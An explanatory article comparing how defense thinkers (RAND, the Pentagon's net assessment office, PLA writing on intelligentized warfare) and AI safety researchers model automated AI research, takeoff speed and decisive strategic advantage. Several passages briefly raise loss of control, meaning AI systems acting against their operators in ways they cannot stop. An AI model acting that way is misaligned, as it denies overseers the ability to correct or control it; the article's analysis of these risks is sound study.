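# How military and national security thinkers model automated AI research

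## The two literatures and the terms they use

Automated AI research is the use of AI systems to do AI research and development, which includes proposing designs, writing code, running experiments and judging the results. The AI may do part of that work or all of it. Governments take an interest because a country that improves its AI faster may gain military and economic power relative to its rivals. Military and security writers and AI safety researchers have reached different conclusions about how automated AI research would affect relations between rival states, and the two groups have mostly written for different readers.

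By late 2026, AI systems wrote most of the code at the leading laboratories and did a growing share of the research. AI research is therefore already partly automated, and the debate is about what happens as that share grows.

Most of the argument depends on a feedback loop. Suppose a laboratory wants to make its models cheaper to train, and its researchers and their AI assistants take ten weeks to find one saving. Each saving pays for a better model, which makes the research 20% faster. If the next saving is no harder to find, it takes a little over eight weeks, the one after that about seven, and the one after that less than six. In theory, the intervals shrink so quickly that infinitely many savings fit into sixty weeks. This can't happen in a real laboratory, because experiments need chips and time to run. If each saving is instead 30% harder to find than the one before, the intervals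 grow to about eleven weeks, then twelve, then thirteen, and progress slows down even though the AI doing the research keeps getting better.

Both cases contain a research feedback loop, in which better AI speeds up AI research and that research produces better AI. Only the first is an intelligence explosion, in which the loop is strong enough that progress keeps accelerating. A software intelligence explosion is one that needs no additional hardware. Safety researchers have built formal takeoff models to work out which case is closer to reality, and others have tried to measure the speed-up directly.

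### Who writes, and for whom

The military and security literature comes from serving officers, military academies, defense ministries and the think tanks that advise them. Its readers plan forces, budgets or policy. Some writers use the battlefield as their unit of analysis, as Chinese officers do when they write about "intelligentized" warfare, a form of war organized around AI. Others use the state and ask how AI changes what one government can do to another.

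RAND's Center for the Geopolitics of AGI is a good example of this second kind. RAND is an American research organization with a long history of defense work. At the center, technologists, strategists, economists and political scientists study how very capable AI would affect relations between states. RAND funds the work from philanthropic gifts and its own operating income. The center has run hundreds of "Day After" games, in which policymakers, company leaders and academics act out their responses to a global disruption driven by advanced AI. The games focus on those responses, and how the AI became so capable is mostly left to the scenario.

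Safety researchers work at AI companies, nonprofits and universities. They write for one another, for the people who run the laboratories and, increasingly, for governments. They usually study either a laboratory (how many chips and researchers it has, and how quickly it produces new models) or a single model (whether it does what its developers intend).

The choice of unit matters because people who choose different units can disagree at length without contradicting one another. Suppose a company announces that its newest model has halved the time the company's research takes. An officer who studies the battlefield wants to know which weapons or staff work this will change, and when the changes will reach troops. A strategist asks how far the company's country now leads and how a rival government will respond. Someone modelling the laboratory asks whether the next halving will come sooner.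 An alignment researcher, whose field is getting AI systems to pursue what their developers intend, asks whether anybody checked the code that the model wrote for training its successor.

### Net assessment

Security analysts also have their own method for studying long rivalries, called net assessment. They compare the rivals' strengths, weaknesses and likely responses over the long run to find where one side has an advantage. It is called "net" because neither side's forces mean much alone. A count of tanks is of little use to a planner who does not know what the enemy has to stop them, or what the enemy will buy in response.

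The method developed in the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment, which Andrew Marshall ran from 1973 until January 2015. Andrew Krepinevich, a former member of its staff, tells the office's history in *The Pentagon’s Endangered Brain Trust* (2025). Henry Kissinger and James Schlesinger, then the secretaries of state and defense, agreed to create the office. They wanted independent judgments of where the military competition with the Soviet Union stood, which way it was moving, where the United States had a comparative advantage or disadvantage, and what problems and opportunities lay ahead. Marshall told his staff to be "relentlessly skeptical" of conventional wisdom, and the office sent its findings directly to the Pentagon's leaders so that nobody in between could weaken them.

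Krepinevich gives the example of the B-1 bomber. Soviet leaders spent heavily on defending their very long borders against aircraft, and a new American bomber would keep them spending on radars, interceptors and missiles that could not threaten the United States. An analyst could not find this benefit by counting the bombs delivered, only by studying how the Soviets tended to react.

The director's official job description was broader than the Soviet case. The Department of Defense (2026) gives the task as comparing the standing, trends and future prospects of American "military capabilities and military potential" with those of other countries. Potential matters for automated AI research because a laboratory that improves its models twice as fast as a foreign rival has not yet added anything to its country's forces, so a comparison of existing forces would miss its lead. A net assessment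 of AI research would compare each side's chips, electricity, researchers and models, and how quickly its armed forces adopt new systems. The assessor would then take up the B-1 question of what the side that believes it is falling behind will do next. It might copy, steal, spend, sabotage or bargain. The assessor would still need an estimate of how fast the research feedback loop runs, which the method does not provide.

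The office's record is hard to judge fairly because it looked 20 to 30 years ahead. Krepinevich, a former insider, credits it with seeing in the 1990s, when few in Washington did, that China intended to build the means to overturn the American-led order. It did this with about a dozen staff and roughly $20 million a year for research. Krepinevich chose this example himself, so it may not be representative.

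On March 13, 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office closed. In a memo obtained by the news site Breaking Defense, he reassigned all the employees, cancelled the related contracts and asked for a plan to rebuild the office in line with his priorities (*Hegseth ‘disestablishing’ Office of Net Assessment, Pentagon’s strategic analysis specialists*, 2025). In *Lights Out at the Office of Net Assessment*, a commentary from the Singapore institute RSIS, Yang (2025) argued that the closure would turn the Pentagon toward short-term concerns, weaken its analysis of Chinese strategy and make miscalculation more likely. Yang seems right about the direction of the effect, but its size is doubtful. The New York Times reported, in an article carried by the Honolulu Star-Advertiser (2025), that the office's influence often depended on who was defense secretary and how that secretary got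 along with the director. Donald Rumsfeld relied heavily on Marshall, but a secretary who did not read the assessments would lose little by closing the office.

The office's current status is less clear. The Washington Post reported in October 2025 that Hegseth had restored it in a downgraded form, with a reduced budget according to the reference entry *Office of Net Assessment*. But the Department of Defense's August 2026 list still shows the director's position as disestablished and names nobody after James Baker, whose tenure ended on the day of Hegseth's memo. The most likely explanation is that a smaller office does the work without the old director's position. In any case, the Pentagon's main office for thinking decades ahead about rivals lost standing during the same period that AI took over much of the coding at the laboratories.

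### Terms that both sides use

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most or all of the cognitive work people do. Writers disagree about how much "most" has to cover. RAND's center deliberately avoids this dispute, hoping to find common ground on practical consequences. That is sensible for a game with many things to settle, but it means two players in the same game may have quite different AI systems in mind. AGI is also distinct from automated AI research. An AI system could be excellent at designing and testing other AI systems, which is the only skill a research feedback loop would need, and still be poor at diplomacy or running a supply depot.

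Superintelligence is AI far better than the best humans at nearly all cognitive work. The philosopher Nick Bostrom did much to popularize the term with his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. In November 2026 the Pentagon renamed its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office the "Super Intelligence Office", part of a wider habit in the US government that year of using "super intelligence" to mean AI in general. The Pentagon said that the office's mission had not changed and that existing programs would continue, according to Military AI's *Pentagon Renames Chief AI Office the 'Super Intelligence Office'* (2026). A week later Vincent (2026), in *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*, reported that experts wanted the Pentagon to publish more about the office, as it had under the old name. The new name is not evidence that the Pentagon has, or is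 about to have, superintelligence in the researchers' sense.

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level research ability to far beyond it. "Fast" and "slow" refer to the length of this period. Bostrom called a takeoff slow if it lasted decades or centuries, moderate if it lasted months or years, and fast if it lasted minutes, hours or days. Many people now call a one-year takeoff fast, though it would be moderate by Bostrom's definition, so the term "fast takeoff" is ambiguous unless a length of time is given.

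A first-mover advantage is a lead that a country or company gains by reaching a capability first, and it may or may not last. The United States' lead in atomic weapons gave it a monopoly for four years, from 1945 until the Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949.

A decisive strategic advantage is far stronger. Bostrom defined it as a level of technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination. A state that could use AI to win any conventional war it chose to fight would still fall short of this if an opponent's submarines could destroy its cities.

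Bostrom was also writing about whichever project first developed superintelligence, and that project could be a company. Security writers tend to substitute a state. This assumes that a government can direct what a private laboratory on its territory has built, and can do so while the lead is still useful.

### Early contact

The idea of the loop is older than either literature in its present form. Its best-known statement is by I. J. Good, a mathematician who was chief statistician in Alan Turing's code-breaking team during the Second World War. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined such a machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, the machine could design a better machine, and Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion.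 He concluded this too quickly, because, as the ten-week example shows, a better designer brings acceleration only if the next design is not too much harder than the last. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the founders of the AI safety field, addressed this gap in his 2013 paper *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*. He treated it as a question of returns, meaning how much more intelligence a system gets by putting its intelligence back into design.

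Good wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Yudkowsky opened his paper with Good's paragraph but omitted this condition, which Bostrom kept in his book. Bostrom also connected rivalry with control by asking both whether the leading project would gain a decisive strategic advantage and whether its makers could control what they had made.

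Little of this reached the US government planning where one might expect to see it first. The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), which Congress set up and former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt chaired, delivered its final report in 2021. NSCAI's *AI and the Future of National Intelligence*, the summary of the report's intelligence chapter, is about adoption. The commissioners wanted an "AI-ready" intelligence community by 2025, with automation at every stage from tasking sensors to distributing reports, and AI systems processing all available data before human analysts reviewed it. One reason they gave for urgency was that the technology was spreading quickly and adversaries could adopt it too. The summary treats AI as a tool that agencies buy and learn to use, and doesn't mention AI that improves AI. However, the commissioners also urged the agencies to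 collect more scientific and technical intelligence on adversaries' capabilities and intentions, which would help anyone worried about a foreign research feedback loop.

### Where the views part

The disagreements are about how fast automated research would run, whether a lead in it would last, and whether the people in charge of the systems could control them.

The answer to one of these questions changes the answers to the others. If a state is six months ahead of its rival and takeoff lasts ten weeks, the rival has almost no time to copy, steal or interfere with the work. If takeoff lasts ten years, a six-month lead matters little unless it grows along the way. Both calculations assume that the leading state controls the AI systems its laboratories have built. Safety researchers use the term loss of control for AI systems acting against their operators' intentions in ways the operators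 cannot readily stop or correct. If that happened in the leading laboratory, the state would have acquired a dangerous system six months sooner, and its strategists would have been wrong to count those months as a lead.

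## Takeoff models from AI safety researchers

A takeoff model describes the research feedback loop mathematically. Modellers borrow most of their tools from economists, who have long studied how much harder new ideas become to find as a field matures. Modellers usually track software efficiency, which is the amount of useful AI work a laboratory gets from a fixed stock of chips. If a new method trains an equally good model with half as much computation, software efficiency has doubled. To forecast the next doubling, they need to know how much research it will take and how fast the laboratory can do it.

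### The arithmetic of r

Many of the models reduce the difficulty of research to one number, r, which is how many times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Cumulative effort is all the research done on the problem so far. If a field has used 1,000 researcher-years and r is 1, the next 1,000 double software efficiency, and the doubling after that takes 2,000. If r is 2, the next 1,000 bring two doublings. If r is 0.5, they bring half a doubling, a gain of about 41%. In symbols, software efficiency S is proportional to E^r, where E is cumulative effort.

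While humans do the research, even a high r doesn't shorten the doubling times by itself, because better software doesn't produce more researchers. This changes once AI supplies the effort. Each doubling of software efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, so effort accumulates twice as fast. But the next doubling is also harder, and takes 2^(1/r) times as much new effort as the last. Dividing the extra difficulty by the extra speed gives:

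next doubling time = last doubling time × 2^(1/r − 1)

When r = 1, the two effects cancel and doublings arrive at a steady pace. When r is above 1, each doubling comes sooner than the last, which is a software intelligence explosion. When r is below 1, each doubling takes longer than the last.

Suppose the first doubling takes two months. At r = 1.2 the multiplier is about 0.89, so the second doubling takes 1.8 months and the third 1.6. The infinite series sums to 2 ÷ (1 − 0.89), or roughly 18 months. At r = 0.7 the multiplier is about 1.35, so the second doubling takes 2.7 months, the tenth takes 29, and the series has no finite sum.

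| r | Multiplier | Time for 5 doublings (32-fold gain) | Time for 10 doublings (about 1,000-fold gain) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 2.83 | 16 years | 3,000 years |
| 0.7 | 1.35 | 20 months | 9 years |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 10 months | 20 months |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 8 months | 13 months |
| 3.6 | 0.61 | 4.7 months | 5 months |

In the table, whether r is above or below 1, the subject of most of the public argument, seems to matter less at the start than one might think. Even at r = 0.7, where there is no explosion, software becomes 32 times as efficient in under two years. The length of the first doubling matters just as much in that period, since halving it halves every time in the table. A planner concerned with the next two years should therefore want to know the starting speed, while r matters more over ten years.

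The arithmetic makes the strong assumptions that the stock of chips stays fixed, AI does all of the research, doubling the number of AI researchers doubles the useful work, and the laboratory can use each improvement as soon as it finds it. It also assumes that r stays constant, though software must eventually approach some physical limit.

### Estimates of r

Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to find out whether r is above 1. Tom Davidson works at Forethought, a research nonprofit that studies the transition to advanced AI. He and Daniel Eth imagined an AI system that could do all of AI research, and argued that its owner could soon run far more copies of it than there are leading human researchers, which would speed up progress at the start. To find out whether progress would then keep accelerating, they compared how quickly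 software had improved with how quickly the number of researchers had grown in several areas of machine learning and computer science. Software had probably improved faster, which in their model means that r is above 1. They also considered whether scarce chips or long training runs would stop the loop, and judged that these would more likely slow it down. RAND later used their numbers in its work on whether a research lead becomes permanent.

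Estimates of r differ a good deal between areas. In *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* (2024), Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, estimated r at about 1.4 for computer vision and about 0.8 for the chess program Stockfish. Nobody knows which of these an automated laboratory would resemble. All such estimates are also hard to interpret because computing power grew alongside the number of researchers. If the extra computing power produced much of the progress, the return to research labor alone, which is what automation would supply, is lower than the history suggests.

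Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, estimated how much progress the loop would produce. They ran many simulations with different guesses about how much AI progress speeds up when AI can first do all the research, the value of r, and how far software is from its limits. They put the initial speed-up between 2 and 32 times, with a median of 8. They put r between 0.4 and 3.6, with a median of 1.2, and let it fall as software neared its limits. They concluded that a software intelligence explosion would have about a 60% chance of producing more than three years of AI progress, at recent rates, in less than one year, and about a 20% chance of producing more than ten years of progress in that time.

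These probabilities depend heavily on the ranges. With a two-month first doubling and a constant r, the high end of the range for r gives a thousandfold gain in five months, while the low end takes three thousand years. If equal proportional steps within that range are equally likely, r exceeds 1 in about 58% of draws, so a somewhat lower range would have made an explosion improbable. The estimate of the limits has even weaker support. In a comment on the forum LessWrong, a co-author of the Davidson and Houlden paper explained that it came from asking various people how far efficiency could rise beyond that of the human brain and having others review the answers. The co-author agreed with critics that this range should have been much wider, which would put more probability on very dramatic explosions.

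### Whether chips would hold the research back

The most serious technical objection is that automated researchers need chips for experiments as well as for thinking. Suppose a company has enough chips for 100 large test runs a year. If it replaces 1,000 human researchers with a million AI ones, it will have many more ideas to test but can still do only 100 large runs a year.

Economists describe this kind of problem with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily one input can stand in for another. If σ is above 1, plenty of labor can make up for a shortage of computing. If σ is below 1, the two are complements and the scarcer one sets a ceiling. A standard formula for research output is

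R = (½L^ρ + ½C^ρ)^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ − 1)/σ,

where L is research labor, C is computing for experiments, and both start at 1. Now let L grow without limit while C stays fixed. At σ = 0.8, output can rise at most 16-fold. At σ = 0.5 it can only double, and as σ nears zero extra labor adds nothing at all. A company could have a billion tireless AI researchers and make progress no faster than before.

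Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, made the first attempt to estimate σ for frontier AI research, using data on research computing and wages. Their two models produced opposite results. In the baseline model, labor and computing were strong substitutes, so a software intelligence explosion could go ahead. In an alternative model that accounted for the growing size of frontier experiments, σ was about zero. The data were thin, and Whitfill and Wu hope to run randomized trials in future. Still, the results are useful because they show that the disagreement depends on whether researchers can learn what they need from small experiments. If they can, better software lets them run more of these on the same chips. But if an idea has to work in a model of the largest size before anyone can trust it, the number of worthwhile experiments barely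 changes.

Davidson (2025) answered the objection in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* He doubted that estimates of σ from other industries apply, since no industry has ever had a sudden, enormous surplus of skilled labor. Taken literally, a low σ also implies that unlimited numbers of the best researchers, thinking at very high speed, could make a laboratory only a few times more productive. He found this implausible because they could choose better experiments, stop failing ones early and look for work that needs less computing. Davidson concluded that a shortage of chips was unlikely to block an explosion in its early stages but might well do so after software had improved by a few factors of ten.

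This seems a good answer to the claim that little would happen. It is a weaker defense of the most dramatic forecasts, because those need the loop to run for a long time, and each substitute for computing power that the AI researchers find is presumably harder to find than the last.

Later work has added bottlenecks without settling how much they slow progress. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists human labor, data, and chips, which a laboratory must divide among running the AI researchers, running their experiments and training the next model. Human labor remains a bottleneck for as long as AI can do only some of the research. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) examines the labor bottleneck in more detail. In its model, efficiency gains let a laboratory run more AI labor on its chips, while capability gains shrink the share of tasks that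 only humans can do. Efficiency gains alone can't remove the bottleneck, because running more copies of a system doesn't help with an essential task that the system can't do. The model leaves out shortages of chips for experiments and training, so it can't be used to judge whether Whitfill and Wu's pessimistic case is right.

### From AI 2027 to the AI Futures Model

The best-known takeoff forecast is *AI 2027*, a story that the nonprofit AI Futures Project published in April 2025. In it, a fictional American company called OpenBrain automates its own research. AI overtakes the best human coders, then the best AI researchers, and then everyone at nearly everything, within months of each other in 2027. In the AXRP interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland, a co-author, explained how the team chose the date. When they began writing, the timeline was close to the median forecast of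 the lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo. Kokotajlo's median had moved later by the time they published, but everyone on the team still considered 2027 one of the most likely years.

The forecast behind the story started from a series of milestones rather than from data on r. The forecasters guessed how long humans alone would need to get from each milestone to the next, then shortened each gap according to how much the AI of that period would speed up the work. For example, if humans would need four years and AI makes research 16 times faster, the gap takes three months. In the resulting model, each doubling of the speed-up took about 0.7 times as long as the one before. In the simple arithmetic above, that would correspond to an r of about 2, well above Davidson and Houlden's median. If the first doubling took two months, the whole series would take less than seven.

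In December 2025 the same group replaced this with AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) and acknowledged errors in its earlier work. The old model for predicting when coding would become automated did not account for software improvements getting harder to find. It also had a bug that exaggerated how much AI would help before then. With median settings, the date for a "superhuman coder" moved from January 2027 to December 2031. The group attributes about two of the five years to a smaller effect from early automation, and one year each to slower growth in chips and staff, counting chips for experiments, and revised guesses elsewhere.

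The new model has three stages. The first ends with an Automated Coder, an AI that could replace a company's entire coding staff. The model estimates when this will happen by extrapolating the length of coding tasks that AI can complete, as measured by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI capabilities. A task's length is the time a skilled human needs to do it. In the second stage, AI acquires research taste, the skill of choosing which experiments to run and learning from the results. Once its taste matches that of the best human researcher, AI can do all of AI research. The third stage runs from there to superintelligence.

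Research taste matters so much in the model because chips are scarce. Faster coding helps less and less when experiments have to wait for chips, but a researcher with better taste learns more from each experiment. The modelers therefore tested whether improvements in taste could keep progress accelerating without extra chips or better coding. With median settings they could not, because each doubling would take 20% longer than the last. (In the simple arithmetic, this corresponds to an r of about 0.8.) But the doublings got shorter in 38% of the simulations, and in 17% they shortened at least as sharply as in the AI 2027 model. Added chips and better coding can still make a takeoff fast when taste alone doesn't.

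Lifland then adjusted the model's output using his own judgment. He gave a 30% chance of reaching superintelligence within a year of the Automated Coder, up from 26% in the model, and a 60% chance of reaching it within three years, up from 43%. He raised the three-year estimate mainly because the model leaves out AI that designs and builds chips or automates the wider economy. He also expected laboratories with abundant AI labor to move toward research that needs less computing power, much as Davidson had argued.

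The AI Futures Project has revised these forecasts twice in 2026. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. A summer update also changed the takeoff part of the model. A laboratory that discovers a better training method has to train a new AI model before it benefits, and the earlier version had left out this step. Including it made very fast takeoffs less likely. But early results from a test of research taste led Lifland to expect taste to improve faster. Another author, Brendan, lengthened any takeoff shorter than six months to six months in a quarter of the simulations, to allow for delays that no mathematical model would include.

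The summer update also has a simpler way of estimating when the Automated Coder will arrive. Kokotajlo guessed that AI was making coders at the leading companies twice as fast as they would be without it, a gain of 1, and thought that an Automated Coder would make them 20 times as fast, a gain of 19. He expected the gain to double every five months. Growing from 1 to 19 takes a little over four doublings, or 21 months, which leads to the spring of 2028. Forecasts based on task lengths and on company revenue gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo somewhat more confident. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the same people chose the inputs for all three methods, and they acknowledge that they may have unknowingly favored their existing views.

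They also compared AI 2027 with events and found that the world was moving at about 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace. They had been right about coding but wrong about China, whose government they had expected to merge the country's AI projects by mid-2026. They saw no sign that it had. This is only one prediction, but it suggests that their forecasts about governments deserve less trust than their forecasts about AI laboratories.

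Since the summer update, the forecasts also assume that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, with no deliberate slowdown. They are therefore closer to an upper bound on the speed of progress than to a prediction. The group doesn't want AI to be developed that fast. In *AI 2040*, a scenario that AI Futures Project presents as a recommendation, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

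### The case for a slower takeoff

AI safety researchers have long disagreed about how fast an AI takeoff would be. Paul Christiano set out the main case for a slow takeoff in *Takeoff speeds* (2018). By "slow" he meant that the world economy would double over some four-year period before it first doubled in a single year. That would still be far faster than the world economy has grown at any time on record.

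Christiano argues that because many well-funded groups are competing to build powerful AI, someone will build a mediocre system for improving AI, and then a good one, before anyone builds an excellent one. The earlier systems will already have sped up research and changed the economy, so the excellent system will arrive in a world that is moving quickly and where rivals have systems nearly as good. One project could jump suddenly ahead only if everyone else had missed something valuable. Yudkowsky disagreed, pointing to human evolution. Fairly modest changes to our ancestors' brains produced a species that could build cities and rockets, so he argued that a small improvement in design can sometimes make an enormous difference to what a mind can do.

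Events up to late 2026 fit Christiano's picture better. AI took over coding at the laboratories gradually, several companies stayed close to the frontier, and the money arrived well before any explosion. But a gradual takeoff isn't necessarily slow enough to manage, though people often assume it is. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on takeoff speeds* compares it to skiing down Mount Everest, where the slopes are continuous but steep. The post discusses an earlier forecast of Davidson's, which was an attempt to model a slow takeoff. In it, AI goes from being able to do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to all of them in about three years, and AI far better than humans follows within another year.

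METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) is a more recent forecast of moderate speed. Its model has eight adjustable quantities, compared with 33 in the AI Futures Model. Its median date for automating more than 99% of AI research is late 2032, when superintelligence would already exist under the AI Futures Model's faster forecasts. This forecast does not depend on complete automation of coding or superhuman research taste. Even so, most of the simulations show AI becoming between a thousand and ten million times more efficient by 2035, and research output rising between 300-fold and 3,000-fold. A government would have a few more years to prepare for much the same outcome.

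There are at least two disagreements. One is about dates, where Kokotajlo and METR differ by a few years. The other is about what happens once AI can do all the research, with predictions ranging from a takeoff lasting a few months to a loop that stalls until somebody builds more chips. The AI Futures Project got both outcomes from a single model by changing its settings. Kokotajlo wrote at the end of 2025 that he expected little evidence on takeoff speed in the coming year, and that the dispute was more about how to model takeoff than about the value of any particular number. He seems right, because a laboratory can measure how much AI speeds up its staff today, but it can't yet observe how research proceeds once it no longer depends on them.

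### From speed to power

A rival state would care most about who benefits from an intelligence explosion. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Three types of intelligence explosion*, argue that this depends on what drives it. If better software alone drives it, power probably ends up with one company or country, because everything happens on chips it already has. If AI also speeds up chip design and the whole industrial process of making chips, the explosion would start more gradually and spread power more widely, since many countries and industries would take part. A chip shortage could therefore change who benefits most, as well as delay an intelligence explosion.

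Kokotajlo (2019) argues in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* that one project could gain such an advantage without a sudden jump, which many people had assumed was necessary. By a soft takeoff he means something like the Industrial Revolution, but 10 to 100 times faster. He argues that in the past, a technological lead of about 30 years was enough for one country to dominate another. If progress runs 10 times faster, the equivalent lead is three years, and if it runs 100 times faster, about four months. A leading AI project might well be that far ahead, and it could maintain its lead by keeping its discoveries secret.

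The argument depends on how fast the leader's knowledge leaks to its rivals. Suppose the leader is six months ahead when progress becomes 20 times faster. If its rivals still need six months to learn what it knows, its lead now equals ten years of ordinary progress. But if spies, departing employees and independent rediscovery also work 20 times faster, the delay shrinks to nine days, and the lead represents the same amount of progress as before. Kokotajlo accepted that his conclusion would fail if leaks sped up tenfold or more. He described the post as an argument by analogy and, at best, one argument among many. Later, in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, he called one of its key arguments "importantly flawed", advised against including the post in a collection of the year's best work, and offered an improved version. The post's comparison between the speed of progress and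 the speed of leaks is still useful, because anyone judging how much power a lead of some months gives will have to make it.

Davidson's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (Forethought, 2025), which he calls speculative and tentative, explores a route to dominance that doesn't involve weapons. The argument starts from the fact that two countries growing at the same steady percentage rate keep the same relative size, but if their growth rates keep rising, the one that started first pulls away, even when the other follows exactly the same path.

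Suppose each country's economy takes four years to double, then two years, then one, then six months, and so on, and that one country is a year ahead. The leader's economy is 1.4 times the size of the follower's after its second doubling and twice the size after its third. By the end of its tenth, just under eight years after it began, the follower has not quite finished its third, and the leader produces more than 99% of their combined output without having taken anything from the follower or broken a treaty. Davidson also considers the possibility that a leader could produce more than 99% of global output, but only if growth keeps accelerating for long enough and the leader tries hard to reach that share.

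A leading country would have to try hard to keep its lead because trade shares the gains with other countries, and technology spreads to them through products, migration and theft. The leader could also run out of natural resources and slow down while the others catch up, which is one reason Davidson considers whether it could use resources in space.

A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* thought that theft of secrets would matter much less than it does now, because once AI has replaced the staff, foreign intelligence services would have no humans with important secrets to recruit. The commenter also thought it would be easy to stop the AI systems themselves from leaking, but that assumes their owners can control them, which safety researchers are far from agreeing on. On this view, even a small country could outgrow the world if it had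 a head start of years, or perhaps months, and if nobody attacked it or cut off its trade. Forethought deliberately sets aside military intervention, so Davidson's result holds for a world in which other powers never use force to stop one country, even as it passes half of global output and then nine-tenths.

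## Chinese military writing on intelligentized warfare

Chinese officers and defense academics have published thousands of articles and commentaries about AI in war. Most are about how the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, could use AI in weapons, command and supply. Very few deal with AI that does AI research, so one has to infer how the PLA thinks about a research feedback loop from how far its concept of intelligentized warfare allows for one.

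### Three stages of modernization

Chinese doctrine divides military modernization into mechanization, informatization and intelligentization. Wang, Lathrop and colleagues (2026) explain in *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* that mechanization gives the PLA modern weapons that match those of other major armed forces in quantity and quality. Informatization uses information technology to draw data from those weapons and connect them. Intelligentization uses AI to manage the vast amounts of data that result, speed up decisions and automate the weapons. An air defense brigade, for example, might buy radars and missiles, then link them in a network, then use software to propose which missile should hit which aircraft. In 2020 Xi Jinping listed the three steps as the way to build a "world-class" force by the middle of the century.

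Chinese theorists often present this sequence as a law of history. Li Minghai of the PLA's National Defense University argues that the way people produce goods determines the way they fight. In his account, agrarian societies fought with handmade swords and spears, industrial societies fought with factory-built tanks and aircraft, and AI will bring a new kind of war in the next age. *PLA's Perception about the Impact of AI on Military Affairs* (Iida 2022), a study from the Japanese defense ministry's research institute, surveyed many such writers and found none who expected AI to have only a minor effect.

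PLA writers disagree about how much intelligentized warfare will differ from what came before. Some call it a revolution, while others see it as the most advanced form of informatized warfare. Iida thinks one reason is that they expect AI to develop at different speeds. Writers who think AI will match or surpass human intelligence fairly soon expect a wholly different kind of war. Those who expect gradual progress, with AI still assisting people, see more continuity. Safety researchers disagree about takeoff in a similar way, but they try to work out the speed from how research proceeds, while the PLA writers assume a speed and work out what it would mean for warfare.

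### Official policy and officers' opinions

The most authoritative texts are also the vaguest. China's 2015 defense white paper described war as evolving toward informatization. The 2019 white paper, *China's National Defense in the New Era*, added that "intelligentized warfare is on the horizon" (quoted in Iida). That phrase places intelligentized war in the future but doesn't define it. Bresnick (2024) points out in *China's Military AI Roadblocks* that Xi had already urged the PLA at the Communist Party's 2017 congress to speed up intelligentization. Under the five-year plan that began in 2021, the PLA was to develop all three stages together.

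*Science of Military Strategy 2020*, a textbook from the National Defense University, has less authority than a white paper or a party plan. *Codifying intelligentized warfare* (Mayer, 2025) describes the textbook as a "decisive doctrinal turn" that makes intelligentized warfare the dominant model of future conflict. This seems too strong, because a textbook can influence how officers think without committing the PLA to a way of fighting. *How Chinese Strategists Think AI Will Power a Military Leap Ahead* (Bassler and Noon, 2021) said that the PLA had not yet adopted even a definition of intelligentization. Bresnick found in 2024 that the PLA had still released no official guidance on its concepts for intelligentized warfare. Mayer also writes that the PLA treats AGI as an extension of intelligentization, but cites a separate Chinese article from 2024 for this, so the claim tells us little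 about the textbook.

Much of what foreign analysts quote comes from *PLA Daily*, the official newspaper of the Central Military Commission, the party body that commands the armed forces. Its editors check that articles fit party and military positions, but a theory article is still one officer's opinion, and another officer may soon contradict it. Articles in technical journals have less political weight, though an engineer writing for other engineers may be franker about what doesn't work.

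### Overtaking on the curve

Lieutenant General Liu Guozhi, a former director of the Central Military Commission's science and technology commission, called intelligentization a "rare opportunity" to "overtake on the curve". The phrase comes from racing, where a slower car may have its best chance of passing on a bend. The United States spent decades building aircraft carriers and military networks, and China would need a long time to match them one by one, but a new form of war could make them less valuable.

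*Battlefield Singularity* (Kania 2017), a report for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, calls this approach "leapfrog development". The PLA would look for a decisive edge in technologies where the United States does not already have one. Kania's example is a swarm of drones sent to overwhelm an American carrier's defenses. A ship with 100 interceptors can't stop 150 drones, however good each interceptor is, and the drones may cost much less than the ship.

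Other PLA writers make the point with the slogan that first-class armies design wars and second-class armies respond to them. One writer compares today's military problems to the horse manure that covered London's streets in the early twentieth century. Nobody found a good way to remove it, but the problem disappeared when cars replaced horses.

The hope of leaping ahead is hard to reconcile with the three-stage sequence. If intelligentization depends on data from informatized weapons, a military that is behind in informatization will be short of the data its AI needs, and the PLA's own researchers complain of this shortage. A military can skip a generation of weapons much more easily than the years of exercises and operations that would have produced the data.

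### The battlefield singularity

Some PLA thinkers expect a "singularity" on the battlefield, which Kania describes as the point where human thinking can no longer keep up with the speed of decisions and combat. This is quite different from an intelligence explosion, though the term suggests one. Suppose a ship has 40 seconds to stop an incoming missile, and an officer needs 60 seconds to read the display and approve a shot. For that decision, the ship has passed the battlefield singularity, even if nobody ever improves its software. An intelligence explosion could happen inside a data center in peacetime without changing how quickly any commander has to act.

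The causes also differ, because an intelligence explosion comes from AI doing AI research, while the pressure on the battlefield comes from the enemy. If one side lets machines choose targets, the other may have to do the same or lose, even when its machines choose worse than its officers would. Kania's report is explicitly about narrow AI, meaning systems built for particular tasks, so the singularity in its title doesn't require AGI. Faster AI research would probably create this pressure sooner and for more military decisions, but that is a further inference.

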